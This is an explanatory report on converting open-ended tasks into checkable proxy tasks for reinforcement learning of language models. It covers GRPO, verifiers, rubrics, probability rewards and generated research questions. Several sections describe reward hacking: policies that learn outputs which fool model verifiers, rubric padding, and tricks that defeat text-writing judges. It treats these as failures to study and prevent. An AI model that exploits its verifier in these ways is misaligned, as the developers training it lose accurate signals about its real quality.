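# Converting open-ended tasks into checkable proxy tasks for reinforcement learning

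## Checkable rewards and what it means to convert a task

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. When the system is a large language model, the output is text. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result, or by running code and recording whether it works. No such program exists for most of what people ask of language models, such as reports, plans and advice. Researchers therefore often train the model on a different task that a program can check, and count on the model also getting better at the task people care about.

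In this report, the *target task* is the open-ended task that the developer wants the model to do well, and the *proxy task* is the checkable task that replaces it in training. A *conversion* turns a target task into a proxy task. For example, a developer who wants good reports on company finances might train the model on questions whose answer is a single figure from the accounts. The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *verifier* is the program or model that determines whether an output earns the reward.

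### From a prompt to an update

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy receives a fixed reward, set to 10, if its output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is correct, and 0 otherwise. The training used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with a stored *reference answer*. The other half were instructions with a constraint, such as a minimum length, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

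Lambert writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook, that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" is more accurate because a check does not always need a single right answer. For example, many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers correctly, and a handful of tests will accept all of them.

The check yields a reward, and a learning algorithm has to turn that reward into a change in the policy. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. Its central idea is to have the policy answer the same prompt several times and to score each output relative to the others. If $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ in a group, its relative score, or *advantage*, is

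$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Lambert uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", whose answer is 77. If the policy writes four outputs and only one reaches 77, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

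| Final answer in the output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 (leaves out 2) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 58 (leaves out 19) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage. The update then makes the tokens of the correct output more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. For each output the algorithm maximises

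$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip limits how much a single update can gain from one output. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a correct output's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain. The last term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. After the update, the policy generates new outputs and the cycle repeats.

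Because the scores are relative, the same correct answer can receive a higher or lower one depending on the other outputs in its group. If three of the four outputs had been right, each would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. A proxy task therefore has to be hard enough that the policy sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation also adds a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. One correct output among sixteen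 would receive an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct output in a group that is half right.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of this loop. Its model, R1-Zero, started as a language model trained only to continue text. At each step, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic. Rules checked the answers, and the model received an additional reward for putting its reasoning between the prescribed markers. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence about tasks of a different form, because AIME answers are numbers, like many of the answers in training.

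The reward depends on the final answer but applies to the whole output, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number becomes more probable along with the number. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake.

### Rewards learned from preferences

When no program can check the output, developers commonly turn to a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score outputs. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, showed people several outputs to the same prompt and recorded which ones they preferred. They then trained a model to give each output a score $r$, such that the difference between two scores equals the log odds of a preference:

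$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred})}{P(y_2 \text{ preferred})} = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

A difference of 0 means that labellers would split evenly, and a difference of 1 means that about 73 in 100 would prefer $y_1$. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so a score can only be used to compare an output with others, not to tell whether it is good.

Unlike a check, a reward model can score any text, including an essay. But its score is an estimate, and training pushes the policy toward whatever raises that estimate, whether or not the text improves. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. DeepSeek-AI observed it in large-scale training and used no reward models for mathematics, code or logic. For general requests, it used a reward model trained on another language model's preferences, but only during the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of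 reinforcement learning. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than the verifiable reward alone.

Writing, research and advice have no built-in check because they lack a criterion that a program can apply. The number of acceptable outputs is not the obstacle, since tests can accept many different correct programs. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where a scorer has to judge clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. These qualities can conflict, as when a more complete explanation is less clear. In research, if the question is truly open, nobody has an answer to compare with. The worth of advice depends on the recipient's circumstances, and sometimes on events years later. DeepSeek-AI names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and describes scaling up reinforcement learning on such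 tasks as an open challenge.

### The general form of a conversion

A conversion avoids the problem by changing the task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, supply a notation that they devised for proxy environments with a hidden answer, and that extends easily to other conversions. In the target task, an output $y$ to an input $x$ has some quality $Q(x, y)$. The quality is real, in that some reports are better than others, but no program computes it. A transformation turns the target task into a proxy task with its own inputs $x'$ and outputs $y'$, for which a verifier returns $V(x', y') = 1$ or $0$. Training then maximises the average of $V$:

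$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(x', y')\,]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy. The developer's hope, which appears nowhere in the formula, is that the average of $Q$ rises as well. A reward model, by contrast, keeps the original task and puts an estimate in the place of $Q$. With a conversion the check can be exact, though it is exact about something else.

Success depends on two conditions. $V$ must judge answers to the proxy question correctly, and skill at the proxy task must carry over to $Q$, so that a policy that earns more reward also writes better reports. Meeting one condition tends to make the other harder to meet, because a narrower question is easier to check but exercises fewer of the skills needed to write a report.

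### How conversions fail

The simplest failure is *verifier error*, in which the check misjudges whether an output meets the check's criterion. For example, a pupil types 0.5 into an online quiz whose answer key lists 1/2, and the quiz marks the answer wrong.

*Specification error* occurs when the check applies its criterion correctly, but the criterion differs from what the target task requires. A call centre that pays its staff per finished call can count the calls perfectly, but staff will still rush customers who have complicated problems.

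*Lack of transfer* means that the policy legitimately improves at the proxy task, but its performance on the target task does not change. For example, a learner driver may master every question in the theory test without getting better at parking, because the test does not exercise that skill. Unlike the call centre's pay scheme, the theory test rewards nothing harmful.

A better checker fixes verifier error but not specification error, so counting the calls more accurately would not help the customers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the clearest experimental case for separating the two errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions using a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a language-model judge marks as met or not met. A rubric keeps the open-ended task, so this is not a full conversion,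 but the same two errors arise.

They used a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On the medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one, so better checking removed much of the verifier error.

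They then compared the medical model trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. Stronger checking roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it further in science, but didn't eliminate it in either. All the evaluators were language models and each configuration ran only once, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the direction was the same in all four main runs.

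The intermediate versions of *DeepSeek-R1* provide some evidence that gains on checkable tasks can fail to transfer to open-ended ones. Between two of these versions, the company applied reinforcement learning mainly to reasoning problems, and accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the same interval, the score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of general user requests that compares a model's answers with those of another model, fell from 77.0 to 73.2, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 55.8. Checking the mathematical answers more accurately would have done little to improve transfer.

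Training on a proxy task can even make a model worse at the target task. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a mathematical proxy task and another on a proxy task built around summaries, then had GPT-4o compare each model's creative writing with the untrained model's. The model trained on mathematics won 40.9% of its comparisons, and the one trained on summaries won 59.1%. So the choice of proxy task can determine whether training helps or harms performance on the target task, even when the same method produces the reward.

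Researchers have tried several kinds of conversion, which differ mainly in what the check examines and in who or what fixed the answer beforehand.

| Conversion | What the check examines | Where the stored answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer research question | The final answer, often a name, date or number | The person or program that wrote the question |
| Predicting the next piece of a text | The policy's prediction of what follows | The text itself, which already contains the continuation |
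| Multiple choice | The option that the policy selects | The label attached to one option when the question was built |
| Tests from a specification | Whether the output passes each test | The specification, from which a person or model derives the expected results |
| Generated puzzles and logic problems | The proposed solution | The program that generated the puzzle, or the puzzle's own rules |
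| Games with a hidden answer | The players' guess about a hidden fact | The game environment, which fixes the fact before play begins |

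## Comparing a free-form answer with a reference answer

The most direct conversion replaces the target task with a question that has a short answer, stores that answer as a reference, and rewards the policy for reaching it. Since the policy answers in its own words, the verifier has to decide whether the response gives the same answer as the reference. It can make a *false rejection*, which denies the reward to a correct answer, or a *false acceptance*, which rewards a wrong one.

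Suppose the question is "A pump moves 12 litres of water in 7.5 minutes. How many litres does it move per minute?" and the reference answer is 8/5. The policy writes four outputs, ending in "8/5", "1.6", "one and three-fifths" and "5/8". Only "5/8" is wrong, because the policy divided the minutes by the litres.

### Matching strings and applying mathematical rules

An exact-match verifier takes the final answer from the output and returns 1 if it matches the reference character for character and 0 otherwise. It accepts "8/5" and rejects the other three answers, two of which are correct. It almost never accepts a wrong answer.

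A rule-based verifier turns both answers into mathematical expressions and compares their values. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, allows for differences in notation, checks symbolic equality and tolerates small rounding errors. Such a verifier accepts "8/5" and "1.6", but would normally reject "one and three-fifths" because it cannot parse the words as an expression.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a test set for verifiers. Its questions come from 41 sources, 22 language models answered them, and at least two people labeled each answer. The final set has 2,000 answers, half of them correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-Verify judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly and 75.6% of algebraic expressions, but only 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of answers in words. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports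 that exact matching scored 50.55% overall on the same set.

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematical answer, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. An audit they cite found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected outputs were correct. Acceptance also varies widely with the checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers. False acceptances are rarer, but one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Test suites for code, by contrast, usually err by accepting wrong programs.

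More complicated mathematical answers are harder to check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94.05% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, this figure doesn't give Math-Verify's overall error rate.

Rules can also check answers to only some of the available questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its exam data had a single numerical answer that rules could check, compared with 45.4% of exam questions from many subjects.

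### A language model as the verifier

A language-model verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the end of the policy's output, and returns "yes" or "no". It can read words as well as symbols, so a good one accepts all three correct answers in the pump example and rejects "5/8". A developer can also use the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes" as a reward between 0 and 1.

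Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rewards from either a rule or a model-based verifier. The questions came from school mathematics and from college exams in at least 48 subjects. The rule gave a reward if the answer contained the reference text. To build the verifier, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge 160,000 outputs and then trained a small model to imitate its judgments.

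| Training reward | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Small verifier, yes or no | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Small verifier, graded | 62.9% | 30.0% |

These runs used 30,000 training questions. In a separate series, the gap widened as the number of questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000. On the many-subject exams, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% under the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% under the small verifier. The evaluation is partly circular because Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final results, so the policy was trained on rewards from a copy of its grader. Su and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between Qwen's grades and GPT-4o's, but two language models can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, provided only about as much information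 as two independent ones.

On *VerifyBench*, language models judged answers much more accurately than rules did. GPT-4o scored 93.15% and the open model gpt-oss-120b 95.85%, compared with 66.95% for the rule-based Math-Verify. Yan and colleagues then built a harder set. They generated about 1.45 million answers, selected 2,000 on which five strong models split three to two, had people label them, and kept 1,000 after removing unsuitable cases. Of these, 709 were wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. A verifier that rejected every answer would therefore score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and the best verifiers reached 87.9%. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Su's experiments, scored 62.4%, but the selection method lowered its score because it was one of the five models.

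Rules and models can also err in different directions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. However, one reward model for mathematics erred in the same direction as the rules, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

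A strong model verifier allows training on some questions that would otherwise be unusable. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote 248,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects, which rule-based verifiers handle badly. Four small models trained on these problems improved by 7.22% to 18.35% on PrincipiaBench, a benchmark of the same kind of problem. They also improved on AIME problems with numerical answers and on multiple-choice science questions. Results were best when gpt-oss-120b was the verifier and the training data contained no multiple-choice questions.

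Aggarwal and colleagues leave out answer options because models use them as clues. On engineering and mathematics questions whose answers are mathematical objects, removing the options lowered o3's score from 69.10 to 62.90 and Qwen3-235B's from 69.33 to 55.58. Some fall is inevitable, because producing an answer is harder than choosing one. But they also examined Qwen3's reasoning on one such problem and found that it worked backwards from the options when it had them. Without them, it made false assumptions and missed a valid case.

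### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A third approach uses no verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ and a final answer $y$. A program then replaces $y$ with the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to $y^*$ after $z$.

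The method follows from exact matching. If only one string counts as correct, the average exact-match reward after a given piece of reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability and $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ equals 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. For example, if some reasoning leads to the reference answer one time in ten, exact matching pays 1 on one attempt in ten and 0 on the others, while VeriFree pays 0.1 every time. The average is the same, but the signal is less noisy, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the update is never higher. The same calculation works for any continuation of a text, which is why researchers also use it to train on ordinary documents.

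Multiplying the probabilities of several tokens makes the reward very sensitive to any one of them. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 is a small change, but it multiplies the product by five, from 0.0063 to 0.0315. RLPR therefore uses the mean, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. It also subtracts the mean probability that the reference has without any reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded just because the reference is easy to guess, and sets negative results to zero.

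The table applies every method to the pump question. The token probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, and the RLPR column assumes that the reference has a mean probability of 0.35 without reasoning.

| Final answer in the output | Probabilities of "8", "/" and "5" after the reasoning | Exact match | Rules | Good model verifier | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 | 0.90, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
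| 1.6 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| one and three-fifths | 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5/8 (wrong) | 0.02, 0.90, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both probability rewards rank the three correct outputs above the wrong one. But training compares each output's reward with the group average, which is 0.28 for VeriFree and 0.35 for RLPR. The outputs ending in "1.6" and "one and three-fifths" fall below the average, so the update makes them less likely even though they are correct. The wrong output still gets some reward from RLPR, because a slash is easy to predict after an 8 regardless of the reasoning.

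Neither score depends on the final answer that the policy wrote, so the reward stays high when the reasoning is sound but the final answer is wrong. RLPR reinforces the wrong answer too, because its update applies to the whole output. VeriFree instead trains the policy to write the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) keeps the policy's own answer and rewards it according to how likely the policy is to write the reference answer after it, on the reasoning that each of two equivalent answers should be likely to follow the other.

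*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing from VeriFree, a probability reward, if it initially gives the reference answer a probability of almost zero. Long answers nearly always have such a low probability, because it is a product of many numbers below 1. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

Within that range, the method works about as well as a model verifier. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, VeriFree reached 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, compared with 65.9% for training with a verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks and found a different order. RLPR averaged 53.6, a rule-based reward 52.6, a published model trained with a separate verifier 52.0, and their rerun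 of VeriFree 49.4. The two studies used different policies, training data and graders, so neither ranking is settled.

Gupta and Joshi's comparison makes RLPR look much stronger than these training results do. They report figures from the RLPR experiments for how often each reward scores a correct answer above a wrong one, as judged by human labels. On general questions, the figure was about 0.90 for RLPR, 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for rules, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in training, RLPR beat rules by one point on average across the seven benchmarks. They add that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this for mathematics by adding equivalent forms of each reference answer, which helped only slightly.

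### What verifier errors do to training

A verifier can make many mistakes and still train a policy well, provided that the mistakes are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1 - \rho^-$. The difference between them, which is what the policy learns from, is

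$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With the MATH-500 error rates above, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. The language model's signal is roughly half as strong, but it still rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Other models tolerated fewer reversals, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

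The formula no longer applies when the policy can influence the verifier's errors. A policy can learn to write outputs that contain no real answer but that a model verifier accepts, and its accuracy can then collapse. False acceptances are therefore usually more dangerous than false rejections, which tend to slow learning and somewhat lower the final result. In one study, fixing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the policy's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

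Gupta and Joshi describe several remedies:

- **Retrain the verifier on outputs that fooled it.** In one study, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found ways to fool the retrained verifiers 8.75% to 31% of the time.
- **Ask a model only when the rules reject.** A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier used in this way added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. This rescues correct answers, but any wrong ones that the model accepts are new errors, and the study didn't report how many there were.
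- **Use a verifier that classifies answers instead of writing out a judgment.** In one comparison, simple tricks fooled the verifiers that wrote text in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers remained robust.

Zhao and colleagues tried a different remedy, AutoVerifier, which runs a language-model verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and groups its recurring mistakes. If a fixed rule can capture a pattern of mistakes, AutoVerifier writes the rule as code and keeps it only if it introduces no new errors on the examples. Patterns that need judgment become additional instructions for the model, since the right verdict can depend on the problem. For example, 1 + 3.14 isn't equivalent to 1 + π in an exact calculation, but may be acceptable in an engineering problem that expects a rounded figure. The code judges a new answer if one of its rules applies, and otherwise the model does.

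On four test sets, AutoVerifier averaged 93.05%, compared with 91.03% for the same model with the standard instructions, and its code eliminated 32.13% of the calls to the model. On *VerifyBench*'s harder set, it scored 92.43%. Its rules are readable code, so a developer can inspect and correct them. But Zhao and colleagues tested it as a judge of finished answers, and accuracy at that task translates poorly into training gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

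### Replacing one final check with a series

All these methods compare a single short answer with a reference. A longer output can satisfy some requirements and miss others, so a reward of 1 or 0 is too coarse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes this point about instruction-following tasks. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use a reference but derive many small checks from it.

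Their method starts with a good answer to the prompt. A language model lists the key points that any answer must address, and then picks keywords of fewer than three words for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. During training, a program finds them in the policy's output and compares their order with the order in the reference. For each key point, the score is

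$$\frac{\text{length of the longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both}}{\text{number of keyword occurrences in the longer list}}$$

Suppose a reference answer about returning shoes contains the keywords "14 days", "receipt" and "refund", in that order. An output with "receipt", "14 days" and "refund" shares an ordered sequence of two keywords with the reference, so it scores 2/3. An output with all three in order and two extra mentions of "refund" scores 3/5, so the policy can't raise its score by stuffing in keywords. The same language model also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

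Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts and tested on five benchmarks of general requests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the average score rose from 11.6 before training to 39.8. Training with a reward model gave 37.3, training with a language model that judged by a rubric gave 37.2, RLPR gave 36.7, and imitating the same 10,000 reference answers gave 36.3. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 38.5. The checks add 0.71% to the computation of a run with random rewards. The averages combine percentages with one benchmark scored out of ten, so they reflect that benchmark very little. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the larger imitation run scored higher, 56.3 to 54.6.

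The check still doesn't test meaning. The answer "Within 14 days and with a receipt, you cannot get a refund" contains all three keywords in the right order and gets full marks for content, although it means the opposite of the reference answer.

### One reference for a task with many good answers

A single reference is enough for the pump question because every correct answer is equivalent to 8/5, but many open-ended tasks have good answers that are not equivalent to one another. Suppose someone asks for a novel to read on a long flight, and ten books would suit them equally well. If the reference names only one of them and the policy recommends all ten equally often, even a perfect equivalence checker rejects nine good outputs in ten. Training then pushes the policy toward that one title, which raises the reward without improving the advice. A stronger verifier won't remove this problem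 because it is a specification error.

The problem can arise even in exam questions. Su and colleagues made their many-subject data by taking multiple-choice questions and deleting the wrong options. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of right answers once its options are removed. Such questions may explain some of the low scores on that data, where even Qwen2.5-72B reached only 22.6%.

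Additional references help to some extent. Jiang and colleagues' policies performed better with three references per prompt than with one. For each key point, the program counts only the reference that best matches the output. But three references can't cover all the good answers to a request for advice, and the references here are probably more alike than three people's answers would be, because a single model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote all the answers in the data.

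RLLM, a second method from Aggarwal and colleagues, can work without a reference. They first train a language model to judge answers, using tasks where the correct judgment is known and outputs from the policy it will later score. The judge then compares several of the policy's outputs to the same prompt, and its comparisons become the reward. They report that this beat conventional reward models and rule-based rewards on mathematics and physics, and also did better on instructions that have no checkable answer. Their trained judge also outperformed a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that was only given instructions on how to judge. Good answers no longer lose reward for differing from a stored one, but on prompts without a reference the reward is again an estimate of quality, and there is no stored answer to check the judge against.

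## Research questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

Some questions have one short answer that takes hours of research to find but only minutes to confirm. They are useful for training research agents, which are models that search for documents, read them and write up what they found. Writers usually create such a question by starting with a known fact, adding constraints until the fact is hard to find, and then asking for it. A question built backwards from its answer is called an *inverted question*.

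### Writing a question from its answer

The best-known inverted questions are the 1,266 in BrowseComp, a test that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how each question writer picked a person, place or thing and asked for it by listing properties that together would identify it. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. Anyone who has the name of the series can confirm the match by looking up its cast. Without the name, a searcher may have to go through the casts of many series, because few websites list actors by their father's job.

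The writers also checked that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, failed to answer it. Most systems in the original evaluation scored below 10%, and the best scored about 50%.

BrowseComp is a test, but developers now generate training questions of the same form and reward the policy for its final answer.

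### Confirming an answer does not show that it is the only one

Suppose an archive holds 20,000 papers. A question writer picks one whose study had exactly 48 participants and whose first author earned a degree in Portugal, then asks which paper has both properties. Each property holds for 1 paper in 200, and the two are independent.

Checking a proposed answer takes a few lookups in the paper and the author's CV. Finding the paper takes much longer, because an agent that cannot search by either property has to open papers one at a time and opens about 10,000 on average before reaching the right one. Even if a search tool could list every paper with 48 participants, the agent would still have about 100 papers to check.

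The writer knows that one paper fits, but others may fit too. The expected number of others is

$$19{,}999 \times \frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{200} \approx 0.5$$

and the chance that there is at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{19{,}999} \approx 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$$

About 39% of questions written this way therefore have more than one right answer, although the verifier stores only one. Because of this specification error, an agent that always finds a fitting paper but can't know which one the writer had in mind would lose the reward on about 21% of the questions.

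The writer can easily check that the answer fits the question, but confirming that no other answer fits would mean checking every paper with 48 participants, which is the same search that makes the question hard to answer.

Adding a third independent constraint that holds for 1 paper in 200 would cut the chance of another right answer to about 0.25%, but it would also give the agent another clue to search for. However, real constraints are often related. If a laboratory in Lisbon always recruits 48 people, perhaps 1 in 20 of the papers by Portuguese-trained authors would have 48 participants. The question would then have about five other right answers on average, and a 99% chance of at least one.

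*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test with 335 questions, checks directly whether each question has other correct answers. Several language models propose as many candidate answers as they can, and people then test each candidate against every constraint. If any candidate other than the reference answer fits, the question is removed. This process can miss answers that no model proposes, so it reduces the risk of multiple correct answers without eliminating it.

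Most checks confirm the stored answer instead. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had 14 students check whether documents supported every clue in 1,005 of the BrowseComp questions. The work took more than 400 hours, and only 830 questions passed, mostly because the students couldn't find enough evidence for the others. So even confirming that an answer fits can be slow when nobody has recorded the evidence, although comparing two short answers is easy.

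### Generating questions automatically

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of questions, which would be expensive to write by hand. Developers therefore have language models write them from documents or collected facts, so that the answer is known before the question is written.

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab describes one such process in its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025):

1. A program moves at random from one entity to another, uses web search to collect facts about each, and builds a network of connected entities. It also collects tables from real websites.
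2. It takes a small part of the network or of a table and turns it into a question and an answer.
3. It makes the question vaguer, for example by merging entities that have similar attributes.

The vaguer wording makes the question harder, but it can also make more answers fit. In the archive example, suppose the writer replaces "exactly 48 participants" with "about 50 participants", which holds for 1 paper in 50. The expected number of other fitting papers rises from 0.5 to 2, and the chance of at least one rises from 39% to 86%. Tongyi Lab says it also describes the questions formally, using set theory, which makes their answers efficient to verify. But such a check can cover only the facts the program has collected, while the agent searches the whole web.

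*KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks AI Research on agents that search company documents, starts from a fixed collection instead. A model receives ten documents and four example questions, explores the collection for up to 60 steps, and proposes eight questions with answers. A program then deletes any question that paraphrases one of 600 existing questions or has the same answer as one of them.

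*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with one document and retrieves others related to it. A language model then uses one of five templates to write a question that requires at least two of these documents to answer. For example, a question may ask for the one entity that meets conditions stated in different documents, or how many entities meet them. The model also has to hide the obvious search terms by making dates vague, replacing names with roles, or turning exact quantities into descriptions. One question starts from a Canadian airline's advertisement for maintenance staff who speak German and leads, through several pages, to the airline's partner company.

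A verifying model rejects questions that a trivial search would answer, that contain their own answer, or that need only one document. The writing model receives the reason for the rejection and can retry a limited number of times.

### What the filters remove

Tongyi Lab and Databricks both have the policy attempt each question several times and drop the questions it always or never answers correctly. GRPO learns nothing from such questions. Databricks uses a different algorithm, which estimates from eight attempts how well the model could do on the question. That estimate is reliable only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

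The filter removes questions that are too easy, but it can't separate broken questions from difficult ones among those the model never answers correctly. Such a question may have no answer in the documents, it may have a wrong reference answer, or it may be a good question that the model can't yet solve. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

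Results from *KARL* suggest that many of the discarded questions were useful. Databricks tested the model on the same questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. Of the questions the model had always failed before training, it answered 37.2% correctly at least once afterward, even though the training data excluded them.

Tongyi Lab recovers some of these questions by repeating the filter during training. As the policy improves, a separate process adds questions that have become moderately difficult, while those that have become too easy drop out. Which questions count as moderately difficult depends on the model that does the filtering. Tongyi Lab trained three versions of its model, which could handle 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on questions chosen with the largest version. The smaller versions reached lower rewards because some of the questions needed more text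 than they could hold.

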